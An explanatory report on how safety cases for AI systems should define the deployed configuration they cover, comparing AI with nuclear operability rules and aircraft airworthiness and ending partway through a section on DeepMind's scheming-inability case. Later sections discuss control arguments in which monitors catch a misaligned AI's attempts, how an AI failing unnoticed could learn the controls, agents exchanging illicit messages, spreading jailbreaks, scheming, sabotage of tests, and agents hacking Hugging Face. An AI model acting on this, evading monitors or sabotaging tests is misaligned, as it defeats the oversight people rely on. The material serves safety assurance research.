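# Matching deployed AI configurations to their documented safety cases

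## What a safety case is and what makes up a deployed AI system

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, for considering a system safe enough to use for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The method comes from older industries and formally began with British nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). AI companies and government institutes are now working out how to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

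A safety case concerns one particular system, and with an AI product it can be hard to say which system that is. A single product name can cover a trained model, the software that runs it, the tools it can call, and several layers of instructions and checks. Different people can change these parts at different times, so the system a developer tests in spring may differ from the one it runs by summer. The safety case supports the summer deployment only if its argument covers the system then in use.

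### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objective defines "safe enough." In their sketch of a case for a frontier system, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million. They expect early cases to set looser objectives, such as a capability threshold used in place of a direct measure of risk. Either way, the objective must be an outcome. A developer who reports having used the best available tests has described a process, and the reader still has to work out whether the system is safe.

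The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an "inability argument". Its top claim is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and the supporting claims are that the system lacks particular dangerous capabilities. A reviewer checks whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports each one. The system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

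Besides arguing that a system is unable to cause harm, a developer can argue that control measures stop a capable system from doing harm, that the system reliably refrains from harm, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not cause harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes this family of arguments as a shift from traditional reasoning about failures to reasoning about a model's behaviour and capabilities. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought that only inability arguments had reasonably established methods, and they expected those arguments to stop working as systems grew more capable.

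Evidence is any observable fact that supports a claim. It can include capability test results, reports from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), expert judgement, or forecasts of how much the system's capabilities might later improve with better prompting.

The scope of a safety case states which system and deployment setting it covers. Buhl and colleagues want it to include a detailed specification of the system, its safeguards and who gets access. They also want the developer to set out in advance which changes, such as later fine-tuning or wider access, the case already covers and which require an updated one. The scope should also include expiry dates, excluded uses and assumptions, such as that a safeguard withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Their sketch of a safety case allows one margin for a year of expected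 gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and another for further training. Once the system exceeds those margins, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) similarly proposes that research papers be required to state which deployed configurations their evidence supports. A configuration here is the full set of parts and settings that determine how a deployed AI system behaves.

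A document can have all of these parts and still contain a weak argument. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Safety cases are harder to write for frontier AI. In a UK AI Security Institute post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct cases were not yet possible. Anthropic published three sketches of arguments for a hypothetical future model and judged that none fully addressed the risk of the model sabotaging its developer's work or tests. It added that a full version could easily run to hundreds of pages.

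### How it differs from a system card and a safety framework

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model or product, describing its evaluations and safeguards. Much of its content could serve as evidence in a safety case. But a safety case must also explain why the evidence gives enough assurance, so it is "not just a collection of decision-relevant information", as Buhl and colleagues put it. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, since system cards arguably make inability arguments already. A reader may conclude from a card's low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities that the product is safe enough to sell. In a safety case, the developer would have to defend that conclusion by explaining why these tests are the right ones, why the threshold is set where it is, and why laboratory scores hold for the product.

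A company safety framework sets policy for the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and a system that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A safety case shows that one particular system meets the company's policy. Buhl and colleagues propose that it also justify the policy itself, by arguing that a system that meets the policy is safe enough.

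Frameworks can also contain promises to write safety cases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained some when Anthropic published its safety case sketches. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in guidelines that covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) but not deployment, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

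### The parts of a deployed configuration

People often say "the model" when they mean the product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" ambiguous and inconsistent. For present-day neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

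Who is to blame for a behaviour can depend on whether it is attributed to the model or to the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model because components outside the model had elicited the behaviour.

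*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends evaluating the model, prompt and surrounding software as a unit. A full inventory of a deployed configuration includes a few more components than these three.

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they contain most of the model's abilities. Developers release them as fixed versions called snapshots, and two snapshots may have the same product name.

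The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model. It selects what text the model receives, stores notes between steps, calls the model repeatedly until a task is finished, and passes the model's requests to tools. The tools are functions such as a file editor, a search engine or a command line. Permissions limit what a call can do, so a file tool that can only read a single folder may have the same name as one that can delete anything on the disk. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes tool adapters as components that invoke external services, so part of a tool's work may happen on another company's computers.

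The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding*, current language model interfaces have a single slot for it, which holds both the safety instructions and the text that configures the scaffold. An engineer who rewrites the prompt to make the scaffold run better is therefore editing text that also contains the safety rules.

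Safeguards are the measures that reduce harm: training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on access. They overlap with the other parts of the system. For example, refusal training is stored in the model's weights, so a new snapshot replaces that safeguard along with the model. Monitoring usually runs as separate software. After its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) alone, and it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

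Runtime settings are the easiest part to overlook. Reasoning effort sets how much computation the model uses before it answers, and session length sets how long it may keep working. Decoding settings control how random the choice of each word is. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a downloadable model, recommends that operators log the model version, quantization, prompt template and decoding settings so they can analyse incidents.

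OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports counting session length as part of a deployed AI system. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company observed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and it paused access. It wrote new evaluations, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. The model's training differed as well as its running time, so the episode does not isolate the effect of a longer session. However, OpenAI named persistence as a cause, because a model that keeps going has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

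### Who can change each part

At least four parties can change a deployed AI system. The developer trains the model and usually operates it. A business customer builds a product on the model or deploys it to staff. For example, one company might design a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's AI system. The other two parties are the user and the outside provider of a tool. The table shows a common arrangement in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, though products differ.

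| Part | Developer | Business customer | User | Outside tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Only through fine-tuning, where the developer offers it | No | No |
| Scaffold | Yes, in its own products | Yes, if it builds its own | Sometimes, if the software runs on the user's machine | No |
| Tools and permissions | Yes | Yes | Often, by connecting an account or approving an action | Yes, by changing how its service works |
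| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, through custom instructions | No |
| Safeguards | Yes | Can add its own filters and limits | Can sometimes approve or block single actions | Only those on its own service |
| Runtime settings | Sets defaults and limits | Yes, within those limits | Often, for reasoning effort | No |

Open weights change the first row completely, because anyone can download the model and retrain their copy. The last column makes record-keeping difficult, because a search company can change what its service returns without the developer or the customer editing anything. The developer's and customer's records of the configuration then stay the same even though the service has changed.

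Developers do try to keep some authority over what others write. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) reserved a top level of platform rules that neither "developers" (its word for those who build on its models, the business customers of the table) nor users can override. Below that level they have wide latitude. Under the October 2025 version, the model should follow their instructions except in specific categories that OpenAI (2025) marks for refusal or a safer form of answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the model is instructed to prioritize the higher authority when two instructions conflict. The ranking governs how the model responds, but a customer can still write anything in the system prompt, and only testing can show whether the model behaves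 as the ranking requires.

### An invented example: the coding agent

In this hypothetical example, a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own inside a customer's codebase. Before launch, the developer writes a safety case using evidence gathered on one configuration, called the assessed configuration. It has one model snapshot, one system prompt, six tools and no internet access. The tools let the agent read files, edit files, search the code, run commands in a sandbox, run tests and submit changes for human review. A second AI model, the monitor, reads every command and alerts staff to suspicious ones.

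The objective is that the agent does no serious damage to the customer's or anyone else's computer systems. The developer argues that the agent cannot reach outside systems and supports this with tests of the sandbox's network controls. It also argues that the monitor will catch harmful actions inside the codebase in time for staff to stop them. It supports this with trials in which red-teamers pushed the agent to misbehave and counted how often the monitor raised an alert. The scope lists only this configuration.

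Three months later, the deployed configuration, the one running for users, is different at one large customer. The developer has moved the agent to a newer snapshot. The customer's engineers have edited the system prompt so that the agent stops less often to ask for confirmation. The agent also has a new web tool, run by an outside company, that lets it search the internet and read pages. The scaffold, the six original tools, the monitor and the product's name have not changed.

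The web tool plainly undercuts the claim that the agent cannot reach outside systems. It is harder to judge whether the rest of the old argument still applies to the running system. The monitor is unchanged, but the trials tested it on the old snapshot's behaviour under the old prompt, and never when the agent had just read a stranger's web page. The newer snapshot might well behave better than the old one, which could make the agent safer than the one in the safety case, but the developer would still have no evidence on file to show it.

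## How nuclear power and aviation define an operable system

Nuclear plants and aircraft also come to differ from the systems engineers analysed. Pumps wear, crews take equipment out of service for maintenance, and owners replace parts with newer designs. Regulators in both industries have had to decide when a machine still counts as the one in the safety analysis, and what its operator must do when it does not.

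### From a safety analysis to daily operating rules

A nuclear safety analysis starts from an imagined accident. Engineers might assume that a main cooling pipe breaks just as the plant loses its connection to the electricity grid. They then work out what each piece of equipment would have to do to keep the reactor core cool. In this accident, a backup diesel generator has to start by itself and power the emergency pumps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "design bases" for these specific functions and the values that engineers choose as bounds for the equipment's design.

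Operators cannot break a pipe to test whether the generator would work, so they need conditions they can check during normal operation. The plant's technical specifications, which are part of its operating licence, set out these conditions. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors (2021 edition) provides model text, but each plant replaces many of the numbers with its own, so the model figures are only typical.

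The central rule is the limiting condition for operation, which the NRC's *Operability Guidance* defines as the lowest level of equipment function or performance at which the plant can run safely. When the plant falls below that level, the operator must shut down the reactor or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit. For electrical power, the model condition covers two connections to the grid and two diesel generators. One generator might be enough in an accident, but the design has to allow for one failing.

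Surveillance tests show whether the plant still meets the condition. About once a month, staff start each generator, check its voltage and frequency, and run it for at least an hour at 4,500 to 5,000 kilowatts. Every six months or so they check that it reaches the right voltage and frequency within ten seconds. Every 18 months they simulate a loss of grid power and confirm that the generator starts unaided and picks up its loads. They also run it for 24 hours without a break.

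If a generator fails, the time limits run from when the senior licensed operator on shift decides that the plant no longer meets the condition. Staff have one hour to confirm that the grid connections are sound, and must repeat that check every eight hours. Within 24 hours they must establish that the other generator does not share the fault. They have 72 hours to restore the failed one. If they miss that deadline, they must stop the chain reaction within six hours and cool the reactor to below about 350°F within twelve. If both generators are out, they have two hours to restore one.

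The plant may therefore run for three days with less backup than its design provides. The NRC accepts this for a limited time because the remaining equipment still gives protection. It also anticipated that an operator with several overlapping faults could keep repairing one as another began, and so run indefinitely without ever meeting the condition. The NRC treats that as a misuse of the time limits.

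### What "operable" means

The NRC defines equipment as operable when "it is capable of performing its specified safety function(s)". The instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling water, lubrication and other auxiliary equipment it needs for that function must also be "capable of performing their related support function(s)".

Suppose a diesel generator passes its monthly start test on Monday, and on Tuesday the pump that sends it cooling water breaks. The generator will still start and reach the right voltage and frequency, so it would pass the test again. But a large engine under load soon overheats without cooling, and the emergency pumps may need power for days. Under the second half of the definition, the generator became inoperable when its cooling pump broke.

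The model specifications cover this case. Cooling water comes from the service water system, which has two trains, or sets of equipment. When one train fails, the operator must follow the rules for that train and for any generator the failure has made inoperable. Both sets of rules allow 72 hours, so the staff have until Friday to fix the pump or begin shutting down.

If someone instead closes a valve and cuts off the water to one generator, the NRC counts the generator as inoperable but the water system as operable, because the system can still serve everything else.

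There is no fixed list of support systems, so operators have to work out which support each function needs and review the answer periodically. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual chapter for inspectors, gives the example of a ventilation system that equipment needs in summer but perhaps not in winter. Electric heating for pipes may be needed in winter but not in summer. Under this approach, the monitor for the coding agent described earlier would be a support system. If the monitor stopped, the agent would be inoperable even though it wrote code as well as before.

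The NRC also prefers staff to test a system in the configuration and conditions in which it would be needed. Where that would be unsafe, the pass mark must be based on an extrapolation between the test conditions and the real ones. Staff may not keep repeating a failed test until the equipment passes, because a pass does not establish that the equipment works if the cause of the earlier failure is unknown.

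### Equipment that works but does not match its documents

A pipe support that differs from the drawings means the plant does not match its documents, but the support might still hold in an earthquake. In 1991 the NRC issued separate guidance on operability and on "degraded and nonconforming conditions", after its staff had applied the earlier guidance inconsistently.

Degraded or nonconforming equipment may still be operable. Equipment is degraded when its qualification or its ability to function has declined. *Evaluation of Degraded and Nonconforming Conditions*, a guide by the engineering firm Becht, quotes an older NRC definition that lists ageing, erosion and improper maintenance among the causes. Nonconforming equipment fails to meet a requirement, perhaps because someone built or modified it incorrectly.

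The 2019 manual chapter no longer defines the two terms and uses the more general term "condition", but the NRC keeps the distinction. When staff find that a design fails to meet a criterion in the plant's licensing documents, they first ask whether the equipment can still perform its safety function. If it can, they correct the mismatch through the plant's ordinary repair programme. Otherwise, they follow the technical specifications, and the time limit for action begins.

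| Does it match its documents? | Can it perform its function? | Example | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A generator that passes its tests and has fuel and cooling | Keep running and testing |
| No | Yes | A pipe support that differs from the drawings but would hold in an earthquake | Keep running and correct the mismatch |
| Yes | No | A correctly built generator with no cooling water | Restore it in the time allowed or shut down |
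| No | No | A wrongly built pipe support that would fail in an earthquake | Restore the function in the time allowed or shut down |

The senior operator on shift decides whether equipment is operable or inoperable. The NRC recognises no state in between, even while engineers are still collecting information. It allows the operator to presume that equipment remains operable until staff find something that would substantially affect its function. After that, the operator needs "reasonable assurance" to call it operable, meaning a high degree of confidence but not certainty.

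Operators also have to assume that the accident happens. They cannot call a weak pipe support operable on the grounds that earthquakes are rare, because the support's function is to hold during one. They can use probabilities to help decide how urgently to investigate, but not to determine whether the equipment works.

The most safety-critical class of pressure-bearing components in a nuclear plant includes pipes that hold the reactor's coolant. If a flaw in one of these pipes fails the engineering code's acceptance standards, and no approved alternative covers it, the NRC expects the operator to declare the pipe inoperable. It does not accept a separate argument that the pipe would probably hold. Operators have more room to show by analysis that a less critical pipe can stay in service temporarily despite a flaw.

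By these standards, the newer snapshot and edited prompt make the coding agent nonconforming, and the web tool would make it inoperable by ending its isolation.

### Which changes a plant may make alone

A repair returns the plant to the state that engineers analysed, whereas a deliberate change moves it to a new one. Section 50.59 of the US nuclear regulations determines whether the operator needs approval first. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers changes to the plant or procedures that the safety analysis report describes, as well as new tests and experiments. The operator may go ahead without a licence amendment only if the technical specifications can stay as they are and the change meets none of a list of criteria. It needs prior approval if the change would do any of the following:

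- make an accident that the report already covers more than minimally more frequent;
- make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
- make the consequences of such an accident or malfunction more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident;
- create the possibility that safety equipment malfunctions with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
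- depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes.

Suppose an operator wants to cool a plant's two generators with outdoor radiators instead of service water. Even if the radiators are more reliable than the old pumps, the operator would need approval if a single storm could wreck both radiators, because the generators could then fail together in a way the report doesn't cover. The operator has to check each criterion separately, so a change that improves safety overall can still require a review.

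Under guidance from the NRC (2001), an operator that makes a change without prior approval must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change did not need it. At least every 24 months, the operator must also send the regulator a brief description of each such change and a summary of its evaluation. The regulator may therefore learn of a change long after the operator has made it, but can still check the reasoning.

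If staff respond to a fault by temporarily altering the plant or a procedure, they must also apply section 50.59 to the alteration, in case it affects something else. Without this requirement, it would be easy to review the original fault carefully but approve the workaround without scrutiny.

These rules can change. In June 2026, the eCFR text of *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* carried a notice that further documents would modify the regulations.

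### Licence Condition 23 in the United Kingdom

British regulation ties the operating limits to the safety case even more directly. Under Licence Condition 23, a nuclear operator must produce an adequate safety case that identifies the limits and conditions needed to keep the facility within a safe operating envelope, the range in which the safety case is meant to hold. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls these limits and conditions operating rules. Its guide for inspectors, *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, applies Licence Condition 23 to every limit in the safety case, including those that the operator has left implicit or never labelled as a rule.

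Safety cases rest on many assumptions that look like background details. A risk analysis may assume that staff perform a certain task once a week, or finish it within an hour. ONR says operating rules can capture such assumptions, so that somebody checks whether they remain true. It also looks for a "golden thread", a clear link from each rule back to the part of the safety case that justifies it. Inspectors should question a rule that managers have introduced without support from the safety case.

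A good rule limits something that a person at the controls can measure. ONR's example is a sealed glovebox for handling plutonium. Analysis shows that the box can safely hold up to four canisters but cannot show that it can safely hold five, so the safety limit is four. If the work needs only one canister at a time, the rule for normal operation should allow only one, and other safety measures should prevent there being more than two. Staff can follow the rule without understanding the physics of a chain reaction, and one extra canister still leaves a margin below the safety limit.

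ONR also expects the margins to allow for measurement error, because otherwise a plant could appear to comply while its true temperature or pressure was outside the limit. ONR wants operators to monitor compliance continuously where practicable.

UK power stations generally write these rules as technical specifications, a format that came from the United States with the Sizewell B plant. The specifications can allow short departures from the normal limits. For instance, a station that normally needs all four emergency feed pumps might run with three for perhaps 24 hours during maintenance, at reduced power or with extra checks on other systems. ONR accepts that shutting down a reactor has its own risks, but it is concerned about "temporary" rules that stay in place for years, and warns operators not to use them to avoid full change control.

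### The two tests of airworthiness

US aviation regulations combine both questions in the definition of "airworthy". An aircraft must conform to its approved type design and be in a condition for safe operation. The type design is the set of drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that the regulator has approved for that model. A new jet with an unapproved part does not conform, even if the part works well. The second requirement covers the individual aircraft's state, including wear and damage, so an aircraft with every correct part still fails if it has a badly worn tyre.

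Airliners have so many parts that something is often broken. Grounding every aircraft until all of its equipment worked would add little safety, so regulators allow flights with some items out of service, under minimum equipment lists. A master list for each type of aircraft sets out which items these are and under what conditions the aircraft may fly without them. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the regulator approves it. A crew might be allowed to depart with one of several duplicate systems broken, provided that mechanics secure it, the pilots avoid icing conditions, and the airline repairs it within a set number of days.

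The list also solves a legal problem, because an aircraft with a broken component no longer matches its type design. US airline rules therefore treat the approved list as an approved change to that design. Engineers have considered the listed departures in advance, so the airline does not have to make a new case each time something breaks.

### Nimrod XV230: a safety case for the wrong aircraft

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct in a bay beside one of the tanks.

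The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet in the years before the crash. The safety case should have identified this hazard, but its analysis of that bay overlooked that the duct carried hot air during flight as well as when crews started the engines. The duct also fed a cooling system, so it could stay hot for long periods. Haddon-Cave found errors throughout the safety case. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified. He also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

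In this case, the duct and the refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for many years, and the analysts described the arrangement incorrectly. Change control would not have caught the error, because it compares a proposed change with the existing description. Someone had to compare the description with a real aircraft and ask how crews used it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a change that outran its assessment

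Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On each flight, faulty readings from a single sensor had triggered MCAS repeatedly.

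In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at lower speeds. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020) found that the aviation regulator's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but that key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not sent the regulator any certification documents that described the increase. The engineers who reviewed the safety assessment therefore evaluated a weaker version of MCAS than the one that would fly.

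In simulator tests, Boeing examined whether pilots could respond when MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) also found that these tests did not reproduce the sensor failure that could cause this, so the test pilots never faced the additional warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The crews of the two flights had to make sense of those warnings and the stabiliser movement at the same time.

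The approved design already included the stronger version of MCAS, so checking each finished jet against that design could not have revealed the change. The design did not match the safety assessment. This was easy to miss because the software kept its name and purpose while one of its limits changed. Boeing made that change before the aircraft entered service, but makers of cars and medical devices now also update software in products that regulators have already approved.

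## Where AI safety cases draw the boundary of the system

An aircraft has a type design and a nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, so an engineer in either industry can look up which machine the regulator approved. AI developers have no such standard document, so each safety case has to define its own system. People have drawn the boundary around the model alone, around the model with its scaffold and safeguards, and around the whole deployment, including its staff and infrastructure. The table applies these boundaries to the coding agent described earlier.

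| Boundary | What the safety case would describe | What the developer would have to show about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The snapshot | No scaffold, prompt or tool that someone might realistically add makes the model dangerous |
| Model with scaffold and safeguards | The snapshot, system prompt, six tools, sandbox and monitor | Staff respond to the monitor's alerts, and customers keep to this configuration |
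| Whole deployment | All of the above, plus the staff, the servers and the rules on access | Users, attackers and outside services stay within the stated assumptions |

A developer who draws the boundary around the model alone has less to describe than one who includes the full product. But the developer also has more to prove, because the safety case has to hold for whatever anyone builds around the model, not just for one product.

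### How the type of argument sets the boundary

A developer cannot choose the system boundary freely, because some safety arguments depend on parts of the system that others leave out. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability and control arguments that the UK AI Security Institute later based its own templates on.

The inability argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it ran on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The product's safeguards are outside the system boundary because they are assumed to be gone. To support the argument, a red team lists the ways that users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the system. The team then designs proxy tasks that any AI capable of carrying out those plans could also do. The developer fine-tunes the model to do the tasks and shows that it still fails.

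Scaffolds are harder to leave out. Users can connect a model to software the red team never considered, and Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will probably not find the best scaffold for any given task. The developer therefore has to argue that better scaffolds would add too little to make the model dangerous, or monitor scaffolds and reassess the model as they improve.

A control argument is about the AI in its surroundings. For example, an AI might be able to develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had unrestricted internet access, but monitoring prevents it from doing so. The system boundary has to include the monitor, because the claim is false without it. Both arguments for the coding agent are control arguments, because one depends on the sandbox and the other on the monitor. A safety case that described only the snapshot could not support them.

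Another question is whose changes the safety case has to follow. Buhl and colleagues define "developer" to exclude companies that build products on frontier AI systems, and they count applying safeguards as part of development. Under these definitions, the customer that rewrote the coding agent's system prompt changed the system but does not have to produce the safety case.

### Dividing a deployment into subsystems

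According to Clymer and colleagues, a safety case covers an "AI macrosystem", which they define as a collection of advanced AI models, non-AI software and humans. The macrosystem contains whatever the AI needs to work and be safe. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for narrowing the deployment if something goes wrong.

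The "deployment setting" is the environment the macrosystem interacts with, which can include users, online services and physical infrastructure. The developer has to specify this setting, for instance by proposing to give 1,000 trial users access through a chat page. The safety case covers a limited period, the "deployment window", and extending it requires a reassessment. Clymer and colleagues expect that developers may have to disclose sensitive details to evaluators, including how they trained the models and what scaffolds they use.

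Nobody can test millions of running models as a unit, so the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems. A subsystem is a small group of AI systems, people and other software, such as one copy of GPT-4 and the models that monitor its outputs. For the coding agent, a subsystem might be a single running agent with its sandbox and monitor. The developer first estimates the risk that a subsystem causes a catastrophe without meaningful help from the others, and then the risk that subsystems cause one together.

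The simplest way to add up the individual risks is to give each of *n* subsystems the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does so is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a million subsystems and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the total is about 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this calculation as too naive, partly because developers would notice some failed attempts and respond. They consider a strict policy in which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear and competent attempt, until evaluators approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches one. If the AI keeps trying and the attempts are independent, the probability is:

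P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed, the monitor catches 38%, and the other 60% fail unnoticed. Of the attempts that either succeed or are caught, the share that succeed is 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. If the same model runs with a weaker monitor that catches only 8%, that share rises to 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

The formula also assumes that staff shut everything down when the monitor catches an attempt. If they ignore the alert, the AI can try again and the estimate is too low. The safety case therefore has to include the response procedure in the system. The attempts are probably not fully independent either, because an AI that fails without being noticed may learn how the controls work. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the AI a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its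 success rate.

Testing subsystems separately can miss dangers that arise between them. Many agents might attack at once, leaving the developer no time to tighten controls after the first failure. A jailbreak might also spread from one agent to another. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that these risks are much harder to assess, because it would be difficult to train a thousand AI systems to coordinate against a mock company. They propose estimating how many illicit messages the agents could exchange unnoticed, and measuring how the quality of dangerous research changes as the number of cooperating agents rises from ten to a thousand. At least one developer now tests a version of this problem. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it has its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from.

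### The whole-system view

Researchers who study safety in hospitals, aircraft and factories tend to start with the setting where people will use an AI system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems as combinations of frontier models, other machine learning components, ordinary software, hardware and human operators. It points out that a model cannot harm anyone by itself. For example, even if a model contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, harm still requires a person with hostile intentions and the necessary resources.

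The proposal joins several arguments into one safety case. The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits from the system and who bears the risks. It depends on an argument about the safety of the system in its setting, which depends on arguments about the models inside the system. Two AI systems may need separate system arguments within the same case, as when an aviation navigation service has one system on the ground and another in the air.

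The arguments have to connect, so that a hazard in the setting becomes a requirement on the model. Habli and colleagues give the example of an experimental AI system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can injure the patient, so the researchers measured how often the system recommended a large change. The original version did so in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers then changed the training objective to penalize large dose changes and gave the model information about relative changes in dose. After retraining, the figure fell to 8%.

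Other hazards might never appear in a test of the model. Under a hospital's written procedure, a nurse may need a prescription before giving an intravenous drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug immediately and the doctor will write the prescription later. An AI system that requires an electronic prescription before proceeding could prevent this and delay treatment, even if its recommendations were perfect.

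A wider boundary can also make the developer's task easier. Habli and colleagues describe an AI component that stabilises a drone in flight. A separate monitor can block unexpectedly large commands to the propellers, which reduces the component's contribution to the risk of a collision. The developer may then be able to accept less demanding requirements for the component, as long as the monitor remains in place.

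Habli and colleagues still include a separate argument for general-purpose models. Some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting, so a developer should look for them before it knows where customers will use the model. Once it knows the setting, the developer also has to assess the safety risk there.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, extends the boundary in time, from the earliest design decisions until the system is retired. It criticises Clymer and colleagues for concentrating on the deployment window. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduce risks throughout design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence for their safety. The paper argues that an AI developer likewise cannot rely on finding no problems just before release while ignoring how it trained the model.

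The paper also objects to splitting a safety case into separate pieces, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This objection seems right if nobody recombines the pieces. But Clymer and colleagues assess interactions after assessing the subsystems, and Habli's own earlier proposal consists of linked modules. Large systems probably have to be divided somehow. Arguing that the pieces fit together is harder than dividing the system, for example arguing that a monitor tested on one snapshot will work on the next.

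### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case addressing the possibility that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro might scheme, or covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The top-level claim was that even a misaligned "AI model X in deployment Y" would be unable to do severe harm.

DeepMind first argued that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

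*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports an external review of this argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that aims to leave no credible "defeaters", meaning doubts that could change the conclusion.

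The reviewers read the safety case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. They then checked the logic of each claim, identified ways the AI could cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the two sides had little contact.

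#### What the reviewers could not identify

The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind had not specified how independently the AI would act, what it could access, how many copies would run, or what would happen when the company updated the model.

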